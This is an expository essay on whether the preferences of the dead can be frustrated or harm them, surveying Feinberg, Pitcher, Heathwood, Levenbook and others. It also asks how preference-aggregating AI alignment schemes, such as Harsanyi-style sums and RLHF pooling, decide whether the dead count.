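# Posthumous Preferences and Whether the Wishes of the Dead Bind an AI

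## What are posthumous preferences, and why must a preference-based AI take a position on them?

A posthumous preference is a preference that a person holds while alive about what happens after their death. Wills and funeral instructions record some of these, but many more go unrecorded. For example, a carpenter may hope that her workshop stays open, or a soldier may hope that his letters stay private.

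People have long asked whether it matters to the dead how such wishes turn out. Aristotle remarked that people think good and evil exist for a dead man as much as for a living one who is unaware of them, giving as examples honours, dishonours and the fortunes of the man's children. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, suggests that the first extended discussion in Western philosophy may be in a 1974 paper by Joel Feinberg. Feinberg and George Pitcher later defended the view that events after a person's death can harm that person. Heathwood's impression is that most people, when asked, say such events cannot harm the dead.

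The question also matters for artificial intelligence. Researchers who want AI systems to serve people commonly describe the aim as satisfying human preferences, and a system with that aim needs a way to determine whose preferences count.

### What it takes to satisfy a preference

Philosophers usually analyse a preference or desire (much of this literature uses the two words interchangeably) as an attitude towards a proposition. To want the rain to stop is to want it to be true that the rain stops. The desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is not, whatever the person feels. In ordinary English, a satisfied customer is a pleased one, and a good deal of confusion about the dead comes from understanding "satisfied" in this ordinary sense.

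Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives an example with living people. A visitor is left alone with a friend's diary, which is marked "Private - Do Not Read". If the visitor reads it and the friend never finds out, the friend's experience doesn't change, but her preference that nobody read the diary has still not been met.

In the case Heathwood uses throughout his chapter, Zed wants to be cremated, but after his death someone buries him instead. What Zed wanted did not happen, so the burial frustrates his desire in exactly the sense in which the visitor frustrated the friend's. One could resist this conclusion by adding to the concept the condition that the person must be alive when the wished-for event occurs. The essay *whether to care about the desires of the dead* sensibly observes that both concepts are consistent and that asking which is the "true" one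 is a poorly defined question, but that the choice between them still matters. Philosophers usually use the concept without the extra condition.

Posthumous preferences have many kinds of object:

- The body: Zed's cremation, or a refusal of autopsy or organ removal.
- Property: Tomasik describes a grandfather who tells a single listener, on his deathbed, that his fortune should go to his favourite grandson.
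- Reputation: a politician wants historians to judge her fairly, or wants an old secret kept.
- Unfinished projects: a composer wants a pupil to complete his last symphony. Another wants her drafts to stay unreleased.
- The welfare of others: a father wants his daughter to recover from an illness that will outlast him.
- The state of the world: a deep ecologist wants a forest left untouched even if no human being is around to see it.

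The headings overlap, since the grandfather's wish concerns both his money and his grandson. The wishes also differ in how closely they concern the person who has them. Zed's wish is about Zed, while the ecologist's is an impersonal preference, meaning one about the world or other people rather than one's own life. It is much less obvious that the ecologist gains anything when the forest survives.

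### What the theories of well-being imply about events after death

Well-being is what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is good as a means or good in some other way, as a painting may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Their implications for the dead are easiest to compare if we assume there is no afterlife. If people could still have experiences after death, a botched funeral could upset them in the ordinary way and there would be no special puzzle. Heathwood makes the slightly stronger assumption that a person stops existing entirely at death.

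The comparison needs a way to measure what an event is worth to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) uses a common one, comparativism. Write $W_E$ for the world in which event $E$ happens, $W_{\sim E}$ for the most similar world in which it does not, and $IV(S,W)$ for the sum of the goods and bads in the life of person $S$ in world $W$. The value of $E$ for $S$ is then

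$$V(S,E) = IV(S,W_E) - IV(S,W_{\sim E}).$$

According to hedonism, pleasure is the only good and pain the only bad. Suppose Zed's pleasures came to 100 and his pains to −50, so that his life was worth 50 to him. It is worth 50 whether the mortician buries or cremates him, so the value of the burial for Zed, compared with cremation, is 50 − 50 = 0. Every other event after his death also has zero value for him, because none of them changes his experiences.

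Desire theories imply a different answer. On the simplest version, it is good for a person to desire that P if P is true and bad if P is false, and the stronger the desire, the greater the good or bad. Suppose Zed's other desires contribute a total of 50 to the value of his life, and his desire to be cremated has strength 10. His life is worth 60 if he is cremated and 40 if he is buried, so burial is 20 worse for him than cremation. This version requires Zed to exist when he wants cremation, but not when the mortician acts.

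An objective list theory holds that certain things are good or bad for people whatever their attitude to them. Whether such a theory allows for posthumous harm depends on what is on the list. Many lists include knowledge, and a theorist who counts knowledge as a good might count false belief as a bad. Heathwood imagines that the actor Christopher Walken dies this year believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year. If Tarantino loses, Walken's life turns out to have contained one more false belief, and so one more bad thing, because of an event after his death. This harm seems minor, but it shows that an objective list theory can allow for posthumous harm without any appeal to desires.

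We cannot quite settle whether posthumous harm is possible by first deciding which theory of well-being is true, because each family of theories has exceptions. Fred Feldman has described a form of hedonism on which a pleasure's value depends partly on whether the thing the person enjoys is real, which can depend on later events. Mark Overvold, by contrast, found it so hard to see how anything after death could serve a person's self-interest that he restricted his desire theory to exclude it. Heathwood concludes that this top-down method may be "something of a mirage", since a philosopher may need a view about posthumous harm to choose a theory of well-being.

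### The preference-utilitarian sum

Utilitarianism in its standard form requires people to maximise total well-being. Preference utilitarianism puts the satisfaction of preferences in the place of well-being: the right act is the one that satisfies preferences most in total, weighted by their strength. As a sum,

$$T = \sum_{i \in N} \sum_{j} s_{ij}\, x_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the strength of person $i$'s $j$-th preference and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the preferred state of affairs obtains and 0 if it does not. (Scoring a frustrated preference as −1 gives the same ranking of acts, so long as the acts do not change who is in $N$ or what they want.)

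Tomasik illustrates the idea with a universe of two people. Chris cares only about building domino towers, with strength 1, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them, with strength 2, so the sum is larger if no towers go up. Now suppose Dorothy dies, having wanted there to be no towers even after her death. If $N$ contains everyone who has ever lived, the sum is still 2 to 1 against the towers. If $N$ contains only the living, it is 1 to 0 in favour. Chris's preference and the formula are the same in both cases, so the result depends on $N$, which someone has to choose.

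The blog post *After the Nightmare* (2012) poses a puzzle about whether the preferences of the dead count. Someone has to kill two of four people, who make up two childless married couples. Under option A, one randomly chosen member of each couple dies. Under option B, both members of one randomly chosen couple die. All four ask for A, so that whoever dies will have a loving spouse to remember them. The blog's readers split about evenly between those who held that unanimous preferences deserve respect and those who held that the preferences of the dead do not count.

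The sum splits the same way, depending on whether $N$ includes the two people who die. Suppose everyone's wish to be remembered by their spouse has strength $r$, and everyone's wish not to lose their spouse has strength $g$. Under A, the two who die are remembered by their spouses and the two survivors lose theirs, for a total of $2r$. Under B, the dead have no surviving spouse to remember them, but the survivors keep each other, for a total of $2g$. Each person has an even chance of dying under either option, so a request for A means that $r$ is greater than $g$, and the sum over all four people favours A. If $N$ excludes the two who die, the totals become 0 for A and $2g$ for B, so the sum favours B.

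The case also shows that "count only the living" is ambiguous. All four people are alive when the choice is made, but only two are alive when its results arrive. A rule that excludes the dead must therefore specify when someone has to be alive to count. Otherwise, it is unclear whether a dying woman's request about her own funeral counts while she is making it.

Deciding that the preferences of the dead count is not enough. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* points out that anyone who wants to maximise desire satisfaction as such has to compare preferences held at different times and for different durations. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that every position a preference utilitarian might reasonably take on past preferences creates new problems.

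### Harm, wrong and weight

People often conflate three questions when they argue about the dead. Can an event after someone's death harm that person? Can the living wrong a dead person? How much should a dead person's wish count against other considerations when someone has to act?

Whether the dead can be harmed and whether they can be wronged have different answers on at least one worked-out view. Ernest Partridge accepts that the living can wrong the dead but denies that they can harm them. Ordinary opinion seems to lean the same way. Barbara Baum Levenbook, whom Heathwood quotes, notes that people generally resist the idea of posthumous wrongs, such as slander or a broken deathbed promise, less than the idea of posthumous harms. For moral theories on which the only way to wrong people is to harm them, though, the two questions have the same answer. Feldman suspects that nothing can "harm"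 a person who no longer exists, but he still thinks that something bad for that person might happen then. Readers who object to the word "harm" can instead ask whether something bad for a person can happen after that person's death, without losing anything important.

How much weight a dead person's wish deserves is a separate question from whether ignoring it harms or wrongs them. Someone may think that burying Zed harms him, but that the harm is slight next to the needs of his living relatives. Someone else may deny that it harms or wrongs him and still give his wish great weight, perhaps because living people worry less when they can trust others to carry out their wills. A preference utilitarian who counts every preference, including impersonal ones, gives weight to the ecologist's wish for the forest to survive without claiming that its survival makes the ecologist's life go better.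 Tomasik leans toward a similar view, though he says he is not completely sure. He finds it counterintuitive that something a person will never know about could violate their preference after they die. But he wants his own preferences about the world to be carried out, not merely to believe that they are, and he sees no good reason to treat the grandfather differently.

### Alignment as preference aggregation

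AI alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. Because "values" is too vague to implement, researchers have mostly used preferences instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this cluster of views preferentism and rejects much of it. Two of the four theses the paper attributes to preferentism concern the target of alignment. Under these theses, a system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and a system that serves many should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

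The technical argument for the second thesis comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a numerical utility function can represent them. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that whenever everyone prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ the AI does too. Harsanyi's theorem then shows that the system's utility function must have the form

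$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x),$$

with fixed weights $w_i$. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, on the ground that an impartial chooser should assume an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people concerned.

The theorem takes a list of $n$ people as given. Suppose a donor left a field to her town as a park, and every living resident would now rather have housing there. If the list includes only the residents, they are unanimous, and the AI must favour housing whatever the weights. If the list also includes the donor, the people on it are no longer unanimous, and the outcome depends on her weight and the strength of her preference. Leaving her off the list has the same effect on the sum as setting her weight to zero.

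Other ways of combining preferences also need a list of whose preferences count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) draws on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about turning individual rankings into a social one. The theorem starts from a given set of individuals. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) accepts that no general method will yield a complete social ranking and proposes that AI systems follow only those social preferences that can be clearly established. The number of such preferences depends on whether "society" includes the dead.

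In practice the list has come about without much philosophy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models, labellers compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Developers almost always pool the judgements of many labellers, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this pooling is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its rank on every ballot. Only the labellers vote, so the procedure excludes the dead without anyone having to decide that it should.

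Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the whole approach on several grounds. When a developer asks people to compare two outputs, their answers may not reflect their welfare or their considered view of what would be best. People's preferences derive from deeper values, change over time and are sometimes incomplete, so they make a poor foundation. Optimising all of humanity's preferences with one system would be computationally intractable, and no developer has the incentive to build such a system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms suited to its role, such as the norms of a good assistant, and have all relevant stakeholders negotiate those norms.

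These are strong objections to maximising a grand total, and a designer persuaded by them no longer has to put a number on the donor's wish for her park. But the dead cannot take part in a negotiation, so someone must still decide whether they are stakeholders and, if they are, who speaks for them. On this account, a good assistant respects the preferences and values of people other than its user, but whoever writes the norms must decide whether those people include the user's late mother.

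Much the same holds for the broader list in Gabriel (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, which separates six things an AI might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. A will is an instruction, and it remains one after its author dies. Dead people reveal no new preferences through their behaviour, because they no longer act. Appealing to their interests raises the three theories of well-being again. Gabriel does ask whether the interests that count are those of "only the people who are currently alive", but the other candidates he raises at that point are the unborn and nonhuman animals.

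He also notes that a system aligned only with present people will take some care of future people, because present people care about them, and that this protection probably weakens with distance. The same reasoning applies to the dead. If a widow wants her husband's ashes scattered at sea because he wanted it, a system that counts only the preferences of the living will count his wish indirectly, through hers. It will give no weight to the wish of a man who outlived everyone who knew him, because nobody is left to want it on his behalf.

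## How did Feinberg and Pitcher argue that the dead can be harmed?

A harm must have a victim, and if Zed no longer exists when the mortician buries him, it is hard to see who the victim of the burial could be. Heathwood calls this the problem of the missing subject and traces it to Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist once it comes, and it has not come while we exist. Epicurus was talking about death itself, but his reasoning applies at least as well to whatever happens afterwards. Someone can consistently believe that dying harms people by depriving them of a better life, but that nothing after death can harm them.

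A person need not exist when the event that harms them happens. In one of Heathwood's examples, a company dumps toxic waste near the house where Jules will be born two years later, and the dumping may well harm Jules. Heathwood therefore states the existence requirement more narrowly: an event is intrinsically bad for a person at a time (bad in itself, rather than through its effects) only if the person exists at that time. The toxic waste case fits this requirement because Jules exists when he falls ill. Zed's burial looks different, since Zed does not exist at any later time to be worse off.

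The requirement limits when someone can be badly off, but it does not require those times to come after the event. Joel Feinberg took ten years to reach an answer that relies on this point.

### Feinberg's surviving interests

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg (1974) proposed the principle that only beings with interests can have rights. He held that interests are made up of desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary beliefs. A redwood has no beliefs, so a law protecting redwoods protects the interests of the people who enjoy them. A corpse seems to lack interests for the same reason. Feinberg called it "a piece of decaying organic matter" and admitted that the dead stretched his principle almost to breaking point.

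Feinberg was unwilling to stop there because of promises. Suppose a man buys life insurance to benefit his children. While he lives, the insurer's duty to pay is only conditional. His death makes payment due immediately, so it does the opposite of cancelling the duty. Feinberg saw that this does not prove that the dead man keeps a right to the payment, because some duties might have no matching right. He preferred to say that some of the man's interests survive him and that other people can press claims based on them, as they can for an animal. He granted that this might be "a kind of fiction", but thought most living people had a real interest in maintaining it.

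Feinberg also thought that surviving interests do not last forever. He wrote that we owe it to the Kennedy brothers not to tell damaging lies about them to people who were once their contemporaries, but that lies about Nero are wrong mainly because they harm people who want to know the truth about the past. Ernest Partridge, quoted in *The interests of the dead* (2006), objected that such a debt would amount to "We owe X to P, and there is no P". Treating P's existence as a fiction doesn't answer this objection, because it explains at most why living people benefit from a practice of acting as though P existed.

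Three years later, in *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977), Feinberg dropped the talk of fiction. He defined harm as the invasion of an interest, and an interest as a stake in something, which a person has when they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. A person may want something without having a stake in it, as when a football fan who has placed no bet desperately wants a team to win. Wants give rise to stakes when they are stable and deep-rooted, and when the person can reasonably hope for the result and do something to bring it about.

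Since people mostly want the thing itself, Feinberg measured harm to an interest by whether the goal fails, whatever anyone feels about it. (Following W. D. Ross, he called getting the wanted thing "fulfilment" and kept "satisfaction" for the pleasant feeling.)

He then proposed that harm is done to interests themselves. When Cain punches Abel on the nose, the direct victim is Abel's interest in having an undamaged nose, and Abel is harmed only derivatively, as its owner. Some interests end when their owner dies. If a novelist wanted to write a great book herself, nobody can do it for her after her death. But other interests, such as those in a good name, a political cause or the happiness of one's children, can still prosper or fail. Feinberg ascribed such failures to the dead person, as creditors charge a dead man's debts to his estate.

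The argument for posthumous harm rests on three versions of a story about a man who spends thirty years building up an institution, partly for the good it will do and partly for his own glory.

- Case A: The institution collapses a month before he dies, and he is in disgrace. His friends hide the truth from him, and he dies contented.
- Case B: The institution flourishes until his death, begins to founder a month later and collapses within a year, taking his reputation with it.
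- Case C: Events go as in Case B, but the cause is a group of conspirators who break solemn promises to him, spread lies and reveal his secret plans.

Feinberg thought that few people would deny the harm in Case A, and that Case B damages the same interests to the same extent. The only relevant difference seems to be that the founder in Case B is dead, which should not matter if interests are the true victims of harm. He added Case C for readers who remained unconvinced. The conspirators in that case wrong somebody, and it can only be the man to whom they made the promises. Feinberg asked why, if we can say that they wronged him even though he no longer exists, we cannot also say that they harmed him.

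Neither comparison settles whether the dead can be harmed. A critic can accept the harm in Case A because the founder is still alive, and reject it in Case B for Epicurus's reason. Case C can also support the opposite conclusion. According to Scarre's *The Vulnerability of the Dead* (2013), James Stacey Taylor thinks that people who break such promises do something wrong that refers to the dead man but do not wrong him. Feinberg's own definition of an interest as a stake raises another problem, because somebody has to stand to gain or lose, and it is unclear who that is once the founder has died.

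In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg withdrew the claim that interests are the true subjects of harm. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, he complained that the claim suggests "a bizarre ontological reification, as if each interest were a little person". He still compared surviving interests to the debts of an estate, but he now identified the victim as the person who had held them. When later events defeat such an interest, he wrote, "we can think of the person who was, as harmed". Waluchow (1986) notes in *Feinberg's Theory of "Preposthumous" Harm* that this new analysis drew heavily on a then-unpublished article by George Pitcher.

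### Pitcher's ante-mortem person

Pitcher's article, "The Misfortunes of the Dead", came out in the same year. Franchitti, in *I Owe It to Her*, quotes his statement of the problem: the dead, if they exist at all, "are so much dust", so how could anyone wrong them? Pitcher replied that we can describe a dead person in two ways, either as they are now (the post-mortem person), who is dust, or as they were when alive (the ante-mortem person). If someone falsely accuses a dead woman of a crime, the accusation is about the woman who once lived, not her ashes. Pitcher held that every wrong against the dead is a wrong against an ante-mortem person.

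Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, follows the argument from wrongs to harms. It goes roughly like this:

1. An event harms a person, or is a misfortune for them, when it is contrary to one or more of their important desires or interests.
2. An event can be contrary to a person's desires even if the person never learns of it.
3. Living people have important desires about what will happen after they die.
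4. Events after their death can be contrary to those desires.
5. Such events can therefore harm the people who had the desires, namely the ante-mortem people.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, the definition of harm. Pitcher called this definition "rough", and Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* points out that he needs at least this much. Showing that a person can be harmed without knowing it removes one obstacle, but it doesn't show that anything harms the dead.

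The five steps also don't explain how an event can harm someone who died before it happened. Pitcher used the example of Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Suppose a genetic condition had made William's early death inevitable. Berkeley would have been miserable if he had known, but in Pitcher's view the misfortune was having a son who was going to die young, and Berkeley had that misfortune whether he knew or not. Suppose also that Berkeley had died before William. It would still have been true during Berkeley's last years that his son was going to die young, so he would still have had the misfortune while he was alive. Pitcher described an event after death as casting a shadow back over the earlier life.

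This example supports Pitcher's view better than most would, because the cause of William's death was already present in Berkeley's lifetime, and a doctor with enough medical knowledge could have found it. In most cases of supposed posthumous harm, there is no such cause to find while the person is alive. Zed's mortician, for example, may not have thought about him at all before he died. To cover these cases, Pitcher makes the more general claim that the later event makes it true that the person suffered a harm before dying, and that the harm consisted in the fact that the event was going to happen.

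Pitcher illustrated "makes it true" with an example about Ronald Reagan, who was president at the time. If the world were to blow up during the next presidency, that would make it true that Reagan was already the penultimate president of the United States during his own term.

### Making something true and causing it

Pitcher thought that backward causation was absurd and denied that his account needed it. Suppose that Zed wants on Monday to be cremated, dies on Tuesday and is buried by Friday. If the burial harms the Zed who was alive on Monday, the mortician can seem to have affected him four days in the past.

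Heathwood gives a more everyday example than the end of the world. Mia smokes a cigarette today and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another. This makes it true that today's cigarette was not her last, but it does not cause any change in the past. The smoke, the ash and the sincerity of her announcement are just as they would have been if she had kept her word. Her claim was about the future, so its truth depends on what happens later. Likewise, whether Zed has a frustrated desire on Monday depends on what the mortician does on Friday, because the desire is about what happens to his body on Friday.

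Feinberg held that it was true all along that Zed had suffered the harm, although nobody could have known it before the burial. His view therefore doesn't require the past to change.

Hauskeller, who is not persuaded, updated the example in 2017. If Donald Trump turned out to be the last president, Pitcher would have to say that Barack Obama was already the penultimate one. But if that was already true, Hauskeller argues, no other president could have followed Trump, and everything that is going to happen will happen necessarily. This seems to be a mistake about necessity. If it is true today that Mia will smoke in five years, it follows that she will smoke, but not that she must. Some philosophers deny, on other grounds, that there are truths about events before anything determines them. They can say that Zed's desire becomes frustrated only on Friday. Heathwood allows that this version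 may have serious problems, but does not think backward causation is one of them.

Hauskeller also complains that on Pitcher's view a life would never be complete. He imagines that someone destroys his philosophical masterwork soon after his death, that a secret copy turns up two hundred years later and makes him famous, and that after a thousand years everyone has forgotten him again. His life then seems to have been bad, then good, then bad again. But if the relevant facts were true all along, the quality of his life doesn't change. Only people's estimates of it do, and the correct estimate depends on exactly what he wanted (to be famous at some point, say, or forever) and on what eventually happens. Even so, if someone's desires concern the distant future, part of their well-being could depend on events a million years away, which Hauskeller finds very counter-intuitive.

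### Objections to placing the harm in the victim's life

Critics can combine the problems of the missing subject and backward causation into a dilemma, which Heathwood sets out. If posthumous harm is possible, the person must suffer it either after death or before. They cannot suffer it after death, because they no longer exist, or before death, because the harm would then precede its cause. So posthumous harm is impossible.

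The question "Can the dead be harmed?" can mean either whether a harmful event can happen after a person's death or whether a person can suffer harm while dead. Pitcher and Feinberg accept the first and reject the second, since they agree that someone who does not exist cannot suffer a harm. They claim that the event can come after death while the harm falls on the person in life. Scarre, who defends them, thinks many of their opponents miss which of the two they reject.

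Taylor accepts that later events can make earlier claims true without any mystery. He thinks Pitcher's defenders still have to show that this holds when the claim is that someone was harmed. That is a fair request, because being the second-to-last president is no worse for Reagan than being the third-to-last, so the example does not show how such a fact could be bad for anyone.

Heathwood answers in two steps. First, burying Zed makes it true that his earlier desire was frustrated, which everybody should accept. Second, anyone who has a frustrated desire at a certain time is harmed at that time because they have it. It follows that Zed was harmed while he was alive, and neither step involves any influence on the past.

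This answers the worry about time, but it depends entirely on the added principle, which a critic can reject for reasons unrelated to time. Walter Glannon, whom Scarre discusses, defines harm as a real change for the worse in a person's body or mind. He grants that the failure of Zed's wish may logically entail something about the living Zed, but denies that an entailment can be a harm. Glannon's definition excludes more than he needs to answer Pitcher, though, since it also seems to rule out the harm in Feinberg's Case A, where the founder is alive and the collapse changes nothing in his body or mind.

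Joan Callahan raised a separate problem about blame. Suppose Zed's mortician buries him through negligence. If the harm falls on Monday, the mortician would seem to be to blame on Monday, four days before doing anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti replied that Pitcher's defenders can assign blame from the time of the act, even if the harm came earlier. That seems right, and the toxic waste case supports it by showing that blame and harm can have different dates whatever we think about the dead. In that case the blame comes first, since the company is to blame from the day it dumps the waste, two years before Jules exists to suffer from it.

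According to Scarre, Feinberg held that the harm begins when the person first acquires the interest that later events will defeat. The founder in Case B would then have been harmed throughout about thirty contented years. Waluchow calls this "preposthumous" harm, and doubts that Feinberg could plausibly explain why posthumous harms come before the events that give rise to them when other harms do not. If a fire destroys a living man's house in June, we would normally say that it harmed him in June, not that he had been its victim since the day he bought the house.

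He adds that it seems correct to say that the founder was *going to be* harmed. But this places the harm in the future, when the founder no longer exists, so the problem of the missing subject returns. Waluchow concludes that we must either find another theory or accept that death makes harm logically impossible. He applies his criticisms to Pitcher as well.

A defender could restore consistency by treating the living in the same way. The owner of the house would then have been harmed throughout the years in which he wanted to keep it, because his desire was going to fail. Posthumous harm would no longer be a special case, but the account of ordinary harm would be strange. Steven Luper, who accepts Pitcher's general approach, concedes that people typically don't think they have got what they wanted until it happens. Heathwood concludes that dating harms to the time of the desire is a significant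 problem for this approach, but that backward causation is not. His further reasons concern desires that people give up during their lives.

Two cases in Scarre's essay test Pitcher's view against intuitions about whole lives. In the first, King Priam of Troy dies while the Greek fleet is still at sea, unaware that it is coming to destroy his city and his family. He still seems a tragic figure, as we would expect on Pitcher's view. In the second, Vin Gough, a painter who craves recognition, never gets it and dies poor and wretched. Years later, galleries pay millions for his pictures. Pitcher's view implies that this fame was good for the living painter, but that sounds strained.

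Scarre's explanation is that well-being has several elements and that the two stories draw attention to different ones, Priam's to the fragility of what he built and the painter's to the misery of his days. To support this, he changes the characters. A Priam who cares only about his own luxury, and not about what happens after his death, loses nothing when Troy falls after he dies. A painter who is confident of his gifts and works for posterity does seem to gain when posterity admires him. The explanation is plausible, but the original case of Vin Gough remains uncomfortable. He too had an important desire for acclaim, so his posthumous fame benefits him under Pitcher's definition. A defender of that definition has to say that the benefit was real but far too small to make up for the life he had.

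### Harm after death, or at no time

Comparing Zed's whole life with and without the burial shows how much worse the burial is for him, but not when it harms him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the timing puzzle, and regards a time within the victim's life as a more promising answer than the time of the event. Some philosophers nevertheless choose the time of the event.

Harriet Baber, one of them, holds that a frustrated desire harms someone at the time when the desired thing would have had to happen. Zed therefore suffers the harm on Friday, and Baber accepts that he does so without existing, which means giving up the existence requirement. Her view matches the way people talk about house fires but works less well for desires about the past. In Heathwood's example, Fabienne, a new fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers, learns that they played in the 2018 World Series and wants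 them to have won it, but they lost. On Baber's view, their defeat was already bad for Fabienne in 2018, before she cared. Dating the harm to the time of her desire gives a better answer.

Others have looked for a compromise. Eden Lin dates the harm to the later of the desire and its object, which gives a sensible answer about Fabienne but places Zed's harm on Friday again. Lin then builds the existence requirement into the theory, which makes posthumous harm impossible. Duncan Purves assigns the harm to the two times together, so part of Zed's harm still occurs when he does not exist.

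Another approach keeps the requirement and looks for something that exists after death to bear the harm. Daniel Sperling posits a "Human Subject", which always exists, though not physically. Christopher Frugé once proposed that people continue after death as abstract objects. Like the interests in Feinberg's 1977 paper, these entities raise the question of whether harm to them is harm to Zed. If the abstract object is not Zed, it is unclear why its misfortunes should be his. If it is Zed, the proposal needs to explain how a man could become an abstract object, and how things could go badly for an object that is not conscious. Belliotti's candidate is a person's life in the sense of a biography, which plausibly does outlast them. But he denies that lowering the value of Zed's biography harms Zed. Frugé has since abandoned his proposal and now agrees with Baber that harm can occur without an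 existing subject.

Eternalism, the view that the past is as real as the present, may make it easier to speak of the living Zed as a real victim, but it does not make him a victim on Friday. On this view, Zed still exists in the sense that he is located at an earlier time, much as a distant town exists somewhere else. Scarre replies that the dodo exists in that sense too, yet it would be odd to infer that dodos are suffering a misfortune now, some three centuries after sailors ate the last of them on Mauritius.

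One can also deny that posthumous harm has a date. Thomas Nagel, writing about the harm of death, observed that a person has a definite place in time but that the good and bad things that happen to the person need not. Heathwood considers three ways of extending this to posthumous harm and doubts all of them. The first is that no harm has a date, but a headache is plainly bad for someone while it lasts. The second is that only unfelt harms that do not depend on desire lack dates, but mocking a living woman behind her back seems to harm her when it happens. The third is that only posthumous harms of this kind lack dates. This is coherent, but the only apparent reason to accept it is that it avoids the problem.

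Immanuel Kant wrote that someone who slanders him a hundred years from now injures him already, because relations of right do not depend on physical conditions of time. Heathwood interprets Kant as placing the injury within the victim's lifetime, as Pitcher later did. Scarre thinks Kant more likely meant that the victim is injured at all times, which would include times long before the victim was born.

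### Levenbook on degradation

Pitcher's account works best when the victim wanted something in particular, whereas Barbara Baum Levenbook's does not depend on what the victim wanted. In *Welfare and Harm After Death*, Levenbook (2013) responds to opponents who hold that an event harms someone only if it makes their welfare lower than some benchmark, and that nobody exists after death. She argues that these claims rule out posthumous harm only if the opponents also assume that no event after a person's death can reduce that person's welfare. She calls this premise Mortality-Bounded Welfare and rejects it.

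Levenbook's counterexample, as Heathwood describes it, begins with someone sexually abusing a woman in a coma. The abuse degrades her, and Levenbook holds that degradation is bad in itself for the person who undergoes it. She then argues that sexually abusing a corpse also degrades the person whose corpse it is, and so harms that person.

This accommodates a woman who never thought about what might happen to her body. Pitcher can include her only by saying she had an important interest in something she never considered. Critics of theories like Levenbook's often object that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it connects with what that person would care about, at least if rational and aware. The objection seems weak here, because most people would care very much. A more serious difficulty is that the woman in the coma still exists, so a critic can accept the first judgement and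 reject the second, just as one can accept the harm in Feinberg's Case A and reject it in Case B.

Levenbook prefers to avoid the question of when a posthumous harm occurs. Heathwood objects that the question is legitimate, and that without a good answer it may be reasonable to reject posthumous harm altogether. The question is also harder for Levenbook than for Pitcher, who can date the harm to Zed to the days when Zed wanted to be cremated. The harm to a woman who never had any attitude to the matter can't be dated this way. She does not exist when the abuse takes place, and there is no more reason to choose the day before her death than any day in her childhood.

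## Must a harm be experienced by the person harmed?

Pitcher assumes that an event can go against people's desires, and so harm them, even if they never learn of it. Anyone who thinks that what people don't know can't hurt them will reject this assumption, and posthumous harm with it. Their principle is called the experience requirement. As Heathwood states it, nothing is good or bad for someone unless it affects their experience. An event affects someone's experience if that experience would have been different without it.

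*Contextual Exceptionalism After Death*, an article on the privacy of dead people's health data, gives a stricter version, which requires the victim to feel the sensations that belong to being harmed. An example from Thomas Nagel shows that this is too strict. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. He feels no distress, but it would be odd to deny that something terrible has happened to him. Heathwood's version can count the injury as a harm, because without it the man would have had quite different experiences. It can also count death as bad for people, since death deprives them of experiences. But if there is no afterlife, it rules out harm from anything that happens after death, including Zed's burial.

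### The case for the requirement

Shelly Kagan asked how something could benefit a person "if it never alters the person at all". A benefit has to be a benefit to someone, and a change that leaves her exactly as she was seems at most to make the world better. Anyone who thinks that distant or secret events can be good or bad for people needs to explain how, although Kagan's question is not yet an argument against that view.

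Hedonism would justify requiring that a harm be experienced, since it implies that events matter to people only through the pleasure and pain they bring. James Stacey Taylor defends hedonism and uses it to argue against posthumous harm. Ben Bramble argues in the opposite direction. He finds posthumous harm hard to believe in, and argues that hedonism gains support from excluding it. Both arguments may be valid, but they can't support each other, since Taylor's conclusion is Bramble's premise.

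Ernest Partridge also treats the impossibility of posthumous harm as a reason to accept the experience requirement. But he has another explanation for that impossibility, which is that nothing happens to the dead because no subject remains. Joan Callahan, who also accepts the requirement, is influenced by the same point. If the lack of a subject already explains why the dead cannot be harmed, the impossibility of harming them gives us little reason to add an experience requirement, which would also apply to living people, who are still subjects.

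L. W. Sumner holds that people fare well when they are satisfied with their lives and their satisfaction is autonomous and informed. On this view, experience is necessary for well-being but not sufficient, and a husband whose contentment depends on a lie may be worse off than he feels. Heathwood lists Sumner among the defenders of the experience requirement, but it is not obvious that Sumner's theory fits Heathwood's wording, since the lie lowers the value of the husband's contentment without changing how it feels. The theory also needs a limit on which facts people must know. If they must be right about the future, then the founder in Feinberg's Case B, who died a month before his institution began to fail, was also uninformed.

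Christopher Belshaw defends a related view about harm itself. *The Vulnerability of the Dead* quotes him as saying that the notion of harm points to "some description of your internal condition", which is worse than it was or would otherwise have been. On his view, nothing can harm dead people because, unlike corpses, they have no internal condition. This view differs slightly from the experience requirement. Suppose a bus kills a woman before she notices her tumour or has any symptoms. The tumour worsened her internal condition but never affected her experience, so Belshaw can say that it harmed her, while a defender of the experience requirement cannot.

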